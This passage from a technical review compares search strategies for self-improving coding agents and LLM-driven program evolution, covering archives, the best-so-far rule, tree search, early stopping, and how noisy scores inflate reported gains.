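The lead over the Huxley-Gödel Machine is three tasks on SWE-bench and nine on Polyglot. Edits of all kinds used similar numbers of tokens, so higher token use does not explain the lead. The best Polyglot agent also scored 93.3% on all 225 exercises, which rules out a lucky choice of subset.

Liu and colleagues conclude that both new kinds of edit contribute, and that cross-lineage edits matter more. But without multi-task edits, the system solved only one more task than the Huxley-Gödel Machine, and without cross-lineage edits it solved two fewer. Either the two kinds of edit help only in combination, or luck accounts for much of the full system's nine-task lead. The researchers acknowledge that they ran few independent searches and used a single budget.

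The agents from the Polyglot runs also differed on other benchmarks. On SWE-bench Pro, which has harder tasks in larger codebases, the starting agent scored 16.7%, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's agent 13.3% and the Mendel Gödel Machine's agent 26.7%. On SWE-bench Multilingual, they scored 41.7%, 43.3% and 55.0%, in the same order. This is good evidence that the Mendel Gödel Machine's agent was better than the Huxley-Gödel Machine's, but only repeated searches could show that the Mendel method reliably produces better agents.

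When a search follows a single lineage, it has no second lineage to borrow from. If it keeps the logs of rejected children, it could compare them with the current version, but they usually differ from that version by one edit, so the comparison is less informative than one with a separate lineage.

### Letting agents rewrite the search rule

In both of these systems, humans wrote the rule for choosing parents. The rule was also fixed in the main experiments of *Hyperagents*, but a smaller experiment let agents edit it. The search began by choosing parents at random from the archive, and agents could replace this with a better rule. Zhang and colleagues compared this search with one that always chose at random and one that used their handwritten rule, which resembles the Darwin Gödel Machine's. They ran each version five times on the paper-acceptance and robot-reward tasks from the main experiments.

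| Choice of parent | Average test score on the two tasks | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Always random | 0.428 | 0.407–0.432 |
| Editable | 0.491 | 0.387–0.512 |
| Handwritten | 0.532 | 0.384–0.586 |

The starting agent scored 0.030. The editable rule did better than random choice and worse than the handwritten rule, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

In every run, the agents quickly rediscovered a well-known method that adds a bonus to each agent's score and makes the bonus smaller for agents that already have many children. Later versions added bonuses for diversity and for recent agents, and some explored more when scores stopped rising. Zhang and colleagues think these rules became too complicated and too sensitive to their settings.

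The design of the experiment may also have held the agents back. The newest agent in the archive chose the parents for the next round, whatever its score. The method for choosing parents therefore followed the latest-version rule, and a bad change to it took effect immediately. An agent's test score also didn't measure how well it chose parents, so there was little pressure to choose them well.

Random choice still achieved about four-fifths of the handwritten rule's gain. In the main experiments, the variant without an archive, which always edited the newest agent, did far worse on the same two tasks. Keeping old versions therefore seems to matter more here than choosing carefully among them. This may be partly because the starting agent failed at basic things, such as giving its answer in the right format. Once an archive contains an agent that gets these right, later edits can always build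 on it.

### Whether improvement skills carry over

Agents from the main experiments in *Hyperagents* later made good editors on the unfamiliar task of grading Olympiad mathematics. Zhang and colleagues did not pick these editors by their own scores. They used the average improvement of each agent's descendants over the agent itself, counting improvements less the more generations they took:

G(i) = average over descendants j of (α<sub>j</sub> − α<sub>i</sub>) × 0.6<sup>d</sup>

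where α is an agent's score and *d* is the number of generations between *i* and *j*. In the earlier example, A would get −18 percentage points and B would get +4, so this measure also prefers B.

They then kept each editor fixed for 50 rounds and measured how much the best grader it produced improved on the starting one. They repeated this with only part of the transferred agent, using five runs in each case.

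| Transferred from earlier runs | Median gain in accuracy | Range over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00 | 0.00–0.13 |
| Only the part that does the task | 0.10 | 0.00–0.56 |
| Only the part that writes edits | 0.62 | 0.55–0.66 |
| Both parts | 0.63 | 0.54–0.63 |

These results are much more consistent than those of the other experiments here. The transferred editors produced a good grader in all ten of their runs, while the original editor did so in one of ten.

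The transferred agents had built tools for tracking scores and files for storing lessons. One agent noted that version 55 had judged papers too harshly and that version 64 was more balanced but less accurate, and proposed combining their strengths. This resembles the Mendel Gödel Machine's cross-lineage edits, but it came from ordinary note-taking. A single-lineage loop could keep such notes too, and SICA already reads the records of its earlier versions. Some of an archive's benefit may therefore come from the records the editor can read, whichever version it edits.

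These skills clearly saved time, but there is less evidence that they lead to better final results. After 200 rounds of self-editing, runs that started from transferred agents reached a median score of 0.640, compared with 0.610 for those that started from the original agent, and the difference was not statistically significant.

### The best-so-far rule

Of these comparisons, only the one between SICA and the Huxley-Gödel Machine includes the best-so-far rule. SICA solved four fewer tasks on SWE-bench and three fewer on Polyglot. This is weak evidence against the rule, since there is only one result per benchmark and SICA also spread its tests over fewer agents. In addition, its SWE-bench run broke down because its prompts had grown too long for the model.

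The correlations are a better reason to doubt the rule of always editing the top-scoring agent. A high score is some evidence of how well an agent's descendants will do, so the rule is better than picking at random. But it keeps returning to the top agent however many edits fail, and would edit A in the example a fourth time. A simple fix would be to move on to the next-best version after several failures in a row. This would require keeping old versions, but no clade statistics, and none of these studies tried it.

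A fair comparison would use the same starting agent and the same method of allocating tests, vary only how the parent is chosen, and repeat each search several times. This need not be very expensive. Wang and colleagues spent about $5,000 on their experiments, so running all of them five times would cost about $25,000, little more than the original SWE-bench run of the Darwin Gödel Machine.

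## Single-candidate and population search at equal budgets

Testing a program that solves a mathematical problem takes less compute than testing an agent, so researchers have been able to repeat searches for such programs many times, comparing different search rules at equal numbers of model calls. In the largest of these experiments, no population method reliably beat the best-so-far rule, and the most elaborate one did much worse. However, the single-candidate methods in these experiments try many edits of the same parent at once, and their reported results are the best of several runs, so they search less narrowly than a loop like SICA's.

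### Two earlier tests

*LLaMEA* (van Stein and Bäck, 2024) includes an early comparison of the best-so-far rule with the latest-version rule. GPT models wrote optimisation algorithms, which are programs that look for the lowest point of an unknown function, and the evaluator scored each algorithm on 24 standard test functions. Each run used 100 model calls, and there were five runs for each combination of model and rule. The best-so-far rule did better with GPT-4 and worse with GPT-4o.

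Under both rules, the prompt included the names and scores of all earlier algorithms and an instruction to refine or redesign the current one. The model could therefore abandon a poor parent in one step, so the choice of parent mattered less than it does in most loops.

Van Stein and Bäck also compared GPT-4 under the best-so-far rule with Evolution of Heuristics, a method that kept a population of five. Evolution of Heuristics varied less from run to run, but its final algorithms were worse. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the population, because Evolution of Heuristics also had no way to repair code that crashed and could only write single functions.

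*Let's Revise Step-by-Step* (Lyu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) removes most differences of this kind by building hill climbing and a genetic algorithm from the same parts. Both use Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the same scoring and about 7,000 tokens per programming problem. The hill climber asks for several revisions of the current program and moves to the best one. The genetic algorithm picks two high-scoring earlier programs and asks the model to combine their strengths.

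| Method | LiveCodeBench | TACO (harder) |
|---|---|---|
| Hill climbing | 38.4% | 13.3% |
| Genetic algorithm | 35.7% | 15.3% |
| Hill climbing, no starting plans | 36.9% | 13.7% |
| Genetic algorithm, no starting plans | 34.3% | 12.9% |

Lyu and colleagues suggest that hill climbing suits problems where the solution is fairly obvious and the work is fixing bugs, while combining programs helps find less obvious solutions. But the genetic algorithm led on TACO by only four problems out of 200, and that was with the normal start, in which the model lists several different plans and writes one program for each. Without the plans, hill climbing led on both benchmarks. This fits the theory of crossover, in which combining parents helps only if they differ.

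The hill climber also doesn't strictly follow the best-so-far rule, because it moves to the best new revision even if that revision is worse than the current program. It keeps the best program overall only as its final answer.

How programs were scored mattered more than the choice between the two methods. Lyu and colleagues trained a separate model to estimate how many revisions a program was from a correct one, so the score reflected what the program could become, much as the clade estimate does for agents. When the hill climber instead scored programs by the share of visible tests they passed, it solved 33.5% of LiveCodeBench problems and 10.3% of TACO problems.

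### Thirty set-ups on three problems

Gupta and colleagues ran a far larger comparison, with more than 3.1 million model calls. They tested 30 search set-ups on 12 pairs of model and problem, made up of four models and these three problems:

- **Circle packing:** fit 26 circles into a unit square so that their radii add up to as much as possible.
- **Heilbronn triangle:** place points in an equilateral triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible.
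- **Second autocorrelation inequality:** find a non-negative function whose convolution with itself is as close to flat as possible.

The baseline uses the best-so-far rule and makes several edits of the same parent in each round. For a given pair, all set-ups got the same number of calls, though some divided them differently between rounds and edits.

| Model | Calls per run | Baseline's rounds × edits | Baseline runs per problem |
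|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-4B | 1,600 | 100 × 16 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 320 | 40 × 8 | 30 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 160 | 40 × 4 | 30 |

Each of the other set-ups had five runs per pair, and its result was the best of the five. Gupta and colleagues then repeatedly drew five baseline runs at random for each pair and took the best of those. The set-up's majority-win score is the share of these trials in which it beat the baseline on at least 7 of the 12 pairs. A set-up no better than the baseline would score about 0.39 on average, rather than 0.5, because a six-six split does not count as a win.

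### Adding the parts of OpenEvolve

OpenEvolve is an open-source version of AlphaEvolve. Gupta and colleagues built up to it from the baseline in five steps:

1. Draw the parent from the *K* best programs instead of always using the best one.
2. Sometimes draw the parent from the full history of programs.
3. Make fewer edits per round and run more rounds.
4. Show the model extra programs as inspiration, drawn from a MAP-Elites grid.
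5. Divide the search among several islands that exchange their best programs.

Larger archives alone brought no reliable gain. The researchers tried archives of 10, 20 and 30 programs, and in their full results only one of 31 comparisons with the baseline had a p-value below 0.05. In that case, GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.954 on the Heilbronn problem with an archive of 10, while the best of the 30 baseline runs reached 0.950. This is weak evidence, because with 30 baseline runs a set-up gets a p-value below 0.05 only if its best run beats all of them, and a set-up only as good as the baseline would do that about one time in seven.

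An archive of the *K* best programs is also quite different from the archive in the Darwin Gödel Machine. The *K*-best archive discards low-scoring programs that could lead to better ones, and its members may be near-copies of one another. Doerr's theorem gives a similar result for populations that use only mutation and keep their best members.

Drawing parents from the full history can bring back stepping stones. The best of the 30 set-ups tested used the best program as the parent 80% of the time and a random earlier program the other 20%. Its majority-win score was 0.914, with a p-value of 0.023. But with 30 set-ups, there is a roughly even chance that at least one will look this good by luck. Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, raised it to 0.678.

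The random draws help only in moderation. When the search always drew its parent at random from the history, its average score fell below the baseline's on nearly every pair.

Full OpenEvolve did worst, with a majority-win score of 0.033. The average scores per run better show how large the differences were.

| Problem and model | Best-so-far | 20% from history | OpenEvolve, one island | OpenEvolve, 3–4 islands |
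|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circles, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.709 | 0.712 | 0.442 | 0.611 |
| Circles, Qwen3-4B | 0.850 | 0.885 | 0.703 | 0.740 |
| Circles, GPT-OSS-20B | 0.968 | 0.967 | 0.944 | 0.953 |
| Circles, GPT-OSS-120B | 0.963 | 0.962 | 0.953 | 0.959 |
| Heilbronn, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.107 | 0.202 | 0.004 | 0.000 |
| Heilbronn, Qwen3-4B | 0.321 | 0.359 | 0.589 | 0.116 |
| Heilbronn, GPT-OSS-20B | 0.830 | 0.922 | 0.652 | 0.892 |
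| Heilbronn, GPT-OSS-120B | 0.774 | 0.833 | 0.754 | 0.694 |
| Autocorrelation, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.941 | 0.942 | 0.914 | 0.894 |
| Autocorrelation, Qwen3-4B | 0.946 | 0.944 | 0.912 | 0.913 |
| Autocorrelation, GPT-OSS-20B | 0.942 | 0.938 | 0.926 | 0.938 |
| Autocorrelation, GPT-OSS-120B | 0.927 | 0.931 | 0.918 | 0.918 |

Each version of OpenEvolve fell below the baseline on 11 of the 12 pairs. Drawing 20% of parents from the history helped all four models on the Heilbronn problem but made little difference elsewhere, apart from Qwen3-4B on circles.

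Most of OpenEvolve's loss came with the fourth step. For nine of the pairs, Gupta and colleagues also report a version with one edit per round but without the inspiration programs. Adding the OpenEvolve machinery to this version lowered the average for eight of the nine pairs. The exception was Qwen3-4B on the Heilbronn problem, which rose from 0.233 to 0.589. On the same problem, GPT-OSS-20B fell from 0.918 to 0.652 and Qwen2.5-3B from 0.209 to 0.004. Qwen2.5-3B's drop to almost zero suggests that something broke, perhaps because small models struggle with several programs in one prompt.

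OpenEvolve's poor result is therefore weak evidence against population search in general. It is evidence against one combination of mechanisms used with these models, and the best set-up in the study also returned to old versions, but much more simply.

### Tree search

The second series of steps led to the search method of TTT-Discover, a system that also retrains its model. Gupta and colleagues tested only the search. It treats the history as a tree in which each program is the child of the one it came from, and values a program by the best score among itself and its descendants, Q(x). The first version, called UCT, edits the program with the highest

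Q(x) + c √( log(N<sub>parent</sub> + 1) / (1 + N<sub>x</sub>) )

where N<sub>x</sub> is the number of times the search has already chosen the program as a parent, N<sub>parent</sub> is the same count for the program it came from, and *c* sets the strength of the bonus.

All ancestors of the best program share its value Q. If edits to the best program keep failing, its bonus shrinks, and the search moves back to an ancestor or across to another branch. The experiments with agents suggest a similar repair for the best-so-far rule, which is to try another version after several failures.

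The next version, PUCT, gives a larger bonus to programs with high scores. Gupta and colleagues then ran more rounds with fewer edits in each, and finally edited several parents at once, as TTT-Discover does.

The largest gains came from the first two changes and were clearest on the Heilbronn problem. UCT raised GPT-OSS-20B's average there from 0.830 to 0.904 when *c* was 1, but lowered it to 0.817 when *c* was 10. The best value of *c* varied between pairs, and the later changes didn't help consistently.

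After correction, none of the 30 set-ups was significantly better than the baseline across the 12 pairs. With only five runs per pair, the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement, so some alternatives may still be better than the best-so-far rule. The results also show that a gain on one problem or with one model is weak evidence that there will be a gain elsewhere.

### Stopping weak runs early

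If no set-up is best everywhere, a researcher can start several and drop those that do badly. Gupta and colleagues found that the ranking of runs after 10% of their rounds predicted the final ranking poorly, with correlations between 0 and 0.47. Halfway through, the correlation was above 0.70 for 11 of the 12 pairs.

They used this to simulate different ways of allocating a budget of five full runs, by resampling the runs they had recorded. The best schedule started 12 runs and kept five after a quarter of the rounds, two after half and one after three quarters. This uses the equivalent of (12 + 5 + 2 + 1) / 4 = 5 full runs.

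| Strategy | Average final score |
|---|---|
| One random set-up, five full runs | 82.49% |
| Best-so-far rule, five full runs | 84.35% |
| Five random set-ups, one full run each | 84.54% |
| Twelve random set-ups, cut to 5, 2 and 1 | 85.75% |

The gain of 1.4 percentage points over the best-so-far rule came almost entirely from the Heilbronn problem. There, Qwen2.5-3B's average rose from 24.5% to 35.1%, while Qwen3-4B's fell from 56.1% to 52.4%.

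Gupta and colleagues conclude that a search should choose its set-up as it goes, but much of the benefit may come just from stopping weak runs. When they drew all the runs from variants of PUCT, the best schedule still averaged 85.65%. Their main comparison lacks the natural control, which would be to start 12 runs under the best-so-far rule and prune them in the same way.

The pruned runs form a population of whole searches that never exchange programs. Each could follow a single lineage, so this method can reduce the damage from a bad early choice without keeping an archive.

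### Hill Sampling

*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) makes a stronger case for the best-so-far rule and recommends trying it before adding an archive or any mechanism for diversity. In each round, Hill Sampling makes *N* separate edits of the best program so far and continues from the highest-scoring edit if it scores at least as well as that program. Accepting ties lets the search drift between programs with equal scores. *N* is either 64 or 512, and the 512-edit version runs for one-eighth as many rounds, so both make the same number of model calls.

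They tested it on circle packing with GPT-OSS-20B and on two other problems. In Erdős' minimum-overlap problem, which they gave to Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, the program looks for a function *h* with values between 0 and 1. The aim is to keep the overlap between *h* and shifted copies of 1 − *h* as small as possible in the worst case. In the third problem, OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct looked for a set of whole numbers *U* with many more differences than sums. The score is

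1 + log(|U − U| / |U + U|) / log(2 max(U) + 1)

where |U − U| and |U + U| count the distinct differences and sums of two members of the set.

| Problem | Hill Sampling | AlphaEvolve | Best earlier published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing (higher is better) | 2.635983085 | 2.635862756 | 2.635983077 |
| Erdős overlap (lower is better) | 0.380898 | 0.380923 | 0.380876 |
| Sums and differences (higher is better) | 1.1095 | 1.1584 | 1.21 |

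The circle-packing record took 14 rounds of 512 edits and less than five hours on eight GPUs. It beats the earlier published record only in the ninth digit, so it mainly shows that a very simple method can match elaborate ones on this problem. The best earlier result on Erdős' problem came from TTT-Discover, which used a much larger model and updated its weights.

These record runs were not part of the equal-budget comparison. They allowed different running times for the programs, and the Erdős record came in round 70, whereas the comparison allowed only ten rounds of 512 edits. In the comparison, each method had three runs per problem. Hill Sampling did best on circles and on Erdős' problem, while all methods did about equally well on sums and differences. Most of the other methods either edited the original program every time or changed the model's weights, so only the further tests on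 Erdős' problem give direct evidence about population search.

### Diversity on Erdős' problem

Beck and colleagues tried these additions to the search on Erdős' problem:

- divide the edits among the *K* best programs
- add random earlier programs as parents, or the ones least similar to those already chosen
- put several high-scoring programs into the same prompt
- run 64 separate groups with eight edits each per step, and merge them after four steps
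- show the model a history of its attempts and their scores
- show it the output from running the current program

All of them lowered performance. This is the most direct evidence against adding diversity to a wide best-so-far search, because the model, the problem and the number of calls stayed the same.

But the test was short, because a budget of 5,120 calls allows only ten rounds of 512 edits. The separate groups couldn't share anything for the first four. An archive is most useful once edits to the best program stop helping. Hill Sampling's record run was still improving in round 70, so the ten-round comparison probably ended before a single lineage would have stopped improving.

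The last addition's failure also shows how much such results depend on the task. In Lyu and colleagues' programming experiments, removing the output from test runs lowered the hill climber's score from 38.4% to 34.8%. An error message can help a model repair a broken program, but it is probably much less helpful for improving a numerical search that already works.

### When the starting program points the wrong way

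On the sums and differences problem, Hill Sampling found its best set in the second round. The other methods reached the same best score. Beck and colleagues found that the starting program, which came from AlphaEvolve, searched only among integers below 250. The best known sets are sparse, and their largest members can be in the millions.

In a separate run, they removed the starting program and told the model that good solutions were sparse and had tens of thousands of members. The score rose from 95.8% to 99.0% of AlphaEvolve's. These percentages understate the change because a set with equal numbers of sums and differences already scores 1. Counting only the gain above 1, the method rose from 69% to about 93% of AlphaEvolve's gain.

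The new run also used a different model, GPT-OSS-20B, and gave programs more time, so the starting code may not explain the whole improvement. The hint supplied knowledge that might not be available for an open problem. Still, the case shows a bias that changing the parent rule may not remove, because an archive that begins with one misleading program will fill up with its descendants.

Removing the starting code does not always help. It left the best score on circle packing unchanged and substantially worsened results on Erdős' problem.

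### Many attempts behind one candidate

The single-candidate methods in these studies carry forward one program but test many others. In the earlier example of an agent that needs two changes at once, the model made both in only 1% of its proposals. The best-so-far rule therefore has a 15% chance of finding both changes in a round of 16 edits, 47% with 64 edits and more than 99% with 512.

These searches also make more proposals per run. The chance of at least one such double change during a run is 14% with SICA's 15 edits, 55% with the Darwin Gödel Machine's 80 edits, and nearly 100% with 1,600 calls. A version that traps a self-editing agent may therefore barely delay a search over small programs. This could explain part of the disagreement between the two kinds of experiment, but not all of it, because larger archives had no clear benefit for GPT-OSS-120B even though it had only 160 calls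 per run.

Taking the best of several runs also reduces the risk of following a single lineage. Under the best-so-far rule, Qwen3-4B averaged 0.32 per run on the Heilbronn problem, while the best of five runs averaged 0.56.

The autocorrelation runs with GPT-OSS-20B show how strongly early choices can shape a lineage. All 30 baseline runs started from the same code, but their final scores fell into two groups. Gupta and colleagues traced the difference largely to the learning rate, which sets how much a program adjusts its solution at each step. All nine final programs with a learning rate of at least 0.1 were in the better group, while 11 of the 16 with a rate of 0.02 or less were in the worse one. If half of all runs land in the better group, a single run misses it half the time, but five runs all miss it only about 3% of the time. Self-editing agents are rarely run several times, because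 each run is so expensive.

### Small models and nearly solved problems

The two largest studies used open-weight models with between 3 and 120 billion parameters, none of them close to the strongest models now available. Model strength clearly affected where the searches got stuck. On circle packing, Qwen2.5-3B mostly adjusted rings of circles and rarely scored above 0.73. Qwen3-4B moved on to denser rows and hexagonal layouts but stalled near 0.95. GPT-OSS-20B treated the task as an optimisation problem, and its best programs chose the centres, calculated the best radii for them, and then searched for better centres.

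A stronger model might need a population even less, because it can make larger changes in one edit. It might also use an archive better, because it can understand several programs at once. We can't tell from these experiments which effect would be larger.

Circle packing also leaves good models little room to differ. Brilliantov, Bamas and Abbé (2026), in *k-server-bench*, argue that many popular mathematical tasks have this problem, because methods' scores soon differ only by tiny amounts and simple random sampling does surprisingly well. Their task comes from the *k*-server conjecture, an open problem about moving servers to meet requests without knowing which will come next. A program must define a function that satisfies thousands of inequalities, so a method either finds a perfect solution or doesn't.

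They gave GPT-OSS-120B 100 evaluations per run on a solved case with three servers on a circle. ShinkaEvolve and LoongFlow are both population methods.

| Method | Perfect with 6 points on the circle | Perfect with both 6 and 8 points | Average score, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent samples | 0 of 10 runs | 0 of 10 runs | 0.907 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 10 runs | 0 of 10 runs | 0.913 |
| LoongFlow | 5 of 10 runs | 2 of 10 runs | 0.938 |

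The average scores are close, but on the easier version only the population methods found perfect solutions. On the harder version, the difference between two successes and none could easily be luck. Brilliantov and colleagues didn't test the best-so-far rule, so the advantage over independent samples may come simply from building on earlier programs, which a single lineage also does.

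## How search space, noisy scores and number of runs change the results

A comparison between two search methods can be unfair even when both have the same budget, because one may start from a more helpful prompt, get luckier test scores or have more runs to choose from. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) measured some of these effects by comparing elaborate search systems with two methods that don't choose parents by score.

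### Search that ignores scores

Independent sampling gives the model the same prompt many times and keeps the best program. Sequential sampling starts with 20 programs. It then picks three at random, regardless of score, from those that ran without errors, and includes them and their scores in the prompt for the next 20. After ten such generations, it starts again from nothing.

Gideoni and colleagues gave both methods and ShinkaEvolve, a population method, $20 for each of nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. All three used Gemini 2.5 models. Sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six problems, and independent sampling did so on four. These are five of the nine:

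| Problem | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing (higher is better) | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Heilbronn, 11 points (higher) | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Sums and differences (higher) | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |

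ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so a second set of runs could have changed several of these results. Still, these problems are poor tests of how to choose a parent if a method that picks parents blindly does about as well as one that carefully manages its population.

The simple methods did even better on ALE-Bench, a set of optimisation problems from programming contests. With 50 programs per problem, each method beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the ten problems. Gideoni and colleagues suggest that ShinkaEvolve, which makes one edit after another, may have followed poor early ideas too far. This would resemble single-lineage bias, even though ShinkaEvolve keeps a population. They also suggest that its small edits waste attempts compared with rewriting the whole program, but they tested neither explanation.

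### Changing the problem instead of the search

In the uncertainty inequality problem, a program looks for a function that gives the lowest upper bound on a constant. The usual formulation builds this function from four terms of a series. With four terms, AlphaEvolve and all three methods in the table improved the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight terms and rescaled them to avoid numerical errors. With the same $20 budget, all three methods reached 0.3482, about twenty times the improvement they had made with four terms.

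Narrowing the search space had the opposite effect. When the researchers limited each circle's radius to 0.1, all three methods stopped at a circle-packing score of 2.514. When several methods plateau at the same score, the cause may therefore be the way people formulated the problem rather than the model or the search.

The prompt can also affect the results. ShinkaEvolve's default prompt for circle packing includes the best known score and recommends particular layouts and optimisation tools. ShinkaEvolve found the best known packing in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a plain description of the task. With only six runs, this difference could be due to chance. If the prompt made no difference, the four successes would include all three default-prompt runs one time in five.

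The same hints made the simple methods worse. Independent sampling's score fell from 2.632 to 2.626, and sequential sampling's from 2.636 to 2.621. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that the prompt's writers tailored it to the mistakes ShinkaEvolve tends to make. If so, giving every method the same prompt does not make a comparison fair when the prompt was tuned for one of them.

### Why searched agents lost to a majority vote

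A mathematical construction can be checked exactly, but an agent's score varies from test to test. Gideoni and colleagues used ShinkaEvolve, independent sampling and ADAS, an earlier system for designing agents, to design scaffolds that help GPT-4.1-nano answer questions from AIME, a mathematics competition. For each method, they tested the candidates three times on each of the 30 questions from 2024 and kept the highest scorer. They then tested the winners on the 2025 questions.

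All the scaffolds found by search lost more than 10% in accuracy between the 2024 and 2025 questions. On the 2025 questions, they all did worse than majority voting, which asks the model the same question five or ten times and takes the most common answer. Majority voting lost only about 5%, so harder questions in 2025 can't explain the whole drop. The winning scaffolds' accuracy on the 2024 questions also fell when the researchers tested them ten times instead of three, because the searches had picked scaffolds that were lucky in testing over ones that were reliably good. With ten tests, the difference between ShinkaEvolve and independent sampling disappeared, and a randomly chosen test of ShinkaEvolve's scaffold beat one of independent sampling's scaffold 49% of the time.

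The size of this effect is easy to work out. Suppose a search produces 20 agents that are all equally good, each with a true pass rate of 40%, and tests each once on 50 tasks. The standard error of a score is

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 50) ≈ 0.069

or about 7 percentage points. The highest of 20 such scores lies on average 1.87 standard errors above the true rate, so the best agent appears to solve about 53% of tasks. The search would report a gain of 13 points when it had gained nothing. With 200 tasks the best agent would still appear to solve about 46%.

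Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula that also covers agents of different quality. If *e* is the standard error and *s* the spread of the true pass rates, the score of the best agent overstates its true rate on average by

κ e² / √(s² + e²)

where κ depends on the number of agents and is 1.87 for 20. This version assumes that the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution. If the true rates also vary by 7 points, the best agent leads the average by about 18 points, and only half of that lead is real.

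SICA gained 36 points on its 50 SWE-bench problems. Even if all 15 later versions had been equally good, picking the one with the luckiest score would explain only about 12 of those points. Luck could more easily explain smaller gains, and picking versions by their noisy scores probably contributed to the gap between the Darwin Gödel Machine's Polyglot scores during the search and on the full benchmark.

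Hu and Tang measured the effect in loops where Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for sorting questions, sorting bank customers' messages and solving school mathematics. In each round, the loop tested four rewrites on a fixed set of questions and kept the best one if it beat the current version. Compared with results on 600 other questions, the loops' final scores were 13 to 20 points too high when the fixed set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points too high when it had 256.

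### How a lucky score blocks later improvements

Under the best-so-far rule, an inflated score also becomes the standard for every later version. Suppose the stored best agent solved 26 of its 50 tasks, although its true pass rate is 40%. A child with a true rate of 46% is better, but it has only a 16% chance of solving the 27 or more tasks needed to replace the stored agent. A child that does replace it will usually have been lucky too, so the standard stays too high.

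Testing the stored agent again would help. If it solved 20 tasks on the retest, the better child would have a 76% chance of beating it. But a child no better than its parent would then be accepted 44% of the time instead of 3%, because an inflated score blocks bad changes as well as good ones.

This may be why Hu and Tang found no clear harm from what they call lock-in. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current version, so a standard that was too high mostly kept out bad ones. The accepted gains are consistent with lucky scores blocking later candidates, but the study doesn't show that this happened. In a test with only three runs, drawing new questions every round did not raise the final gain. Stricter rules didn't help either. A loop that confirmed each winner on the other half of the questions ended an average of 1.6 points below one using the ordinary rule,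 a difference that chance could explain. Requiring a statistically significant improvement lowered results by 7 to 12 points on the question-sorting task.

This kind of noise affects agents much more than mathematical programs. A valid circle packing stays valid even if the program found it by luck, so its stored score is accurate, whereas an agent's stored score may be partly due to luck. This could partly explain why the best-so-far rule has done well on mathematical problems but looked worse in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

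### Whether an archive is less exposed

A lucky score has less effect on the choice of parent when the search keeps an archive. If the lucky agent above were one of 20 equally good agents without children, the Darwin Gödel Machine's formula would choose it about a tenth of the time, whereas the best-so-far rule would choose it every time. An archive also keeps good versions that scored low by chance. The Huxley-Gödel Machine averages out some of the remaining luck by pooling an agent's results with those of its descendants.

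A noisy test often misorders scaffolds with similar scores but still finds a good group. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?*. They took 24 searches in which every scaffold had answered all 300 questions, and worked out what the scores would have been if most scaffolds had answered only 60 random ones. For two scaffolds whose full scores differed by at most three points, the reduced test ranked the better one first only 63% of the time. Yet the ten scaffolds it ranked highest were on average only 0.8 points worse than the true top ten.

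The advantage ends when the search must return a single candidate. Hu and Tang also tested GEPA, a system that keeps a pool of instructions and returns the one with the best validation score. With 16 validation questions, the gain measured on GEPA's validation scores was 38.8 points on the question-sorting task, but the real gain was 19.2. On the bank messages, the measured gain was 18.8 points and the real gain was 1.2.

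### Testing the best candidates again

Measuring every agent accurately would be expensive. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that reducing the standard deviation of an AIME score to half a percentage point would take more than 60 repeats of each question. They propose an evaluation cascade, which gives every candidate a short test and then repeats it many more times for the top 20% or so. They estimate that this costs about half as much as giving every candidate all the repeats.

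The search picks the finalist with the highest probability of dominance, which is the chance that one random test of a candidate beats one random test of every other finalist. With this rule and the cascade, independent sampling found a scaffold that beat all those found by earlier searches. However, it only did about as well as a vote among ten answers, which requires no search.

Luo and colleagues tested population searches with a cascade, in which each scaffold first answered 20% of the questions and only those scoring in the top quarter answered the rest. With ShinkaEvolve, the cascade used a little over half as many evaluations as giving every scaffold all the questions. Its final scaffolds averaged 69.5% on new questions, compared with 69.7% without the cascade. Their own method gives all scaffolds many of the same questions, chosen because earlier scaffolds disagreed on them, and then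 tests the finalists further. It averaged 70.8% with those final tests and 69.1% without them. Differences this small may be due to chance, since each setting had only three runs.

Testing two agents on the same tasks makes the comparison more precise because some of the luck cancels out. If two agents each solve 40% of tasks and are tested on separate sets of 50, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. If they are tested on the same 50 tasks and only one agent solves the task in a fifth of cases, the standard error is about 6 points.

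None of this gives an unbiased estimate of the loop's total gain. To get one, Hu and Tang recommend testing the first and last versions on 64 questions not used for selection. This removed the average bias in their loops, although a single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points.

### Many short runs or a few long ones

The number of runs can change which method looks best. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) compares three population methods, all using GPT-5 mini, on five tasks, with 40 runs of 200 rounds for each method on each task. OpenEvolve follows fixed rules, AdaEvolve adjusts how much it explores, and EvoX also rewrites its rule for selecting programs. The table ranks the methods by their average result for one run and by their best result across all 40.

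| Task | Ranking with one run | Ranking with 40 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudcast (sending data cheaply between data centres) | AdaEvolve, OpenEvolve, EvoX | EvoX, AdaEvolve, OpenEvolve |
| PRISM (scheduling for language-model servers) | AdaEvolve, EvoX, OpenEvolve | AdaEvolve, then a tie |
| Transaction scheduling | AdaEvolve, EvoX, OpenEvolve | AdaEvolve, OpenEvolve, EvoX |
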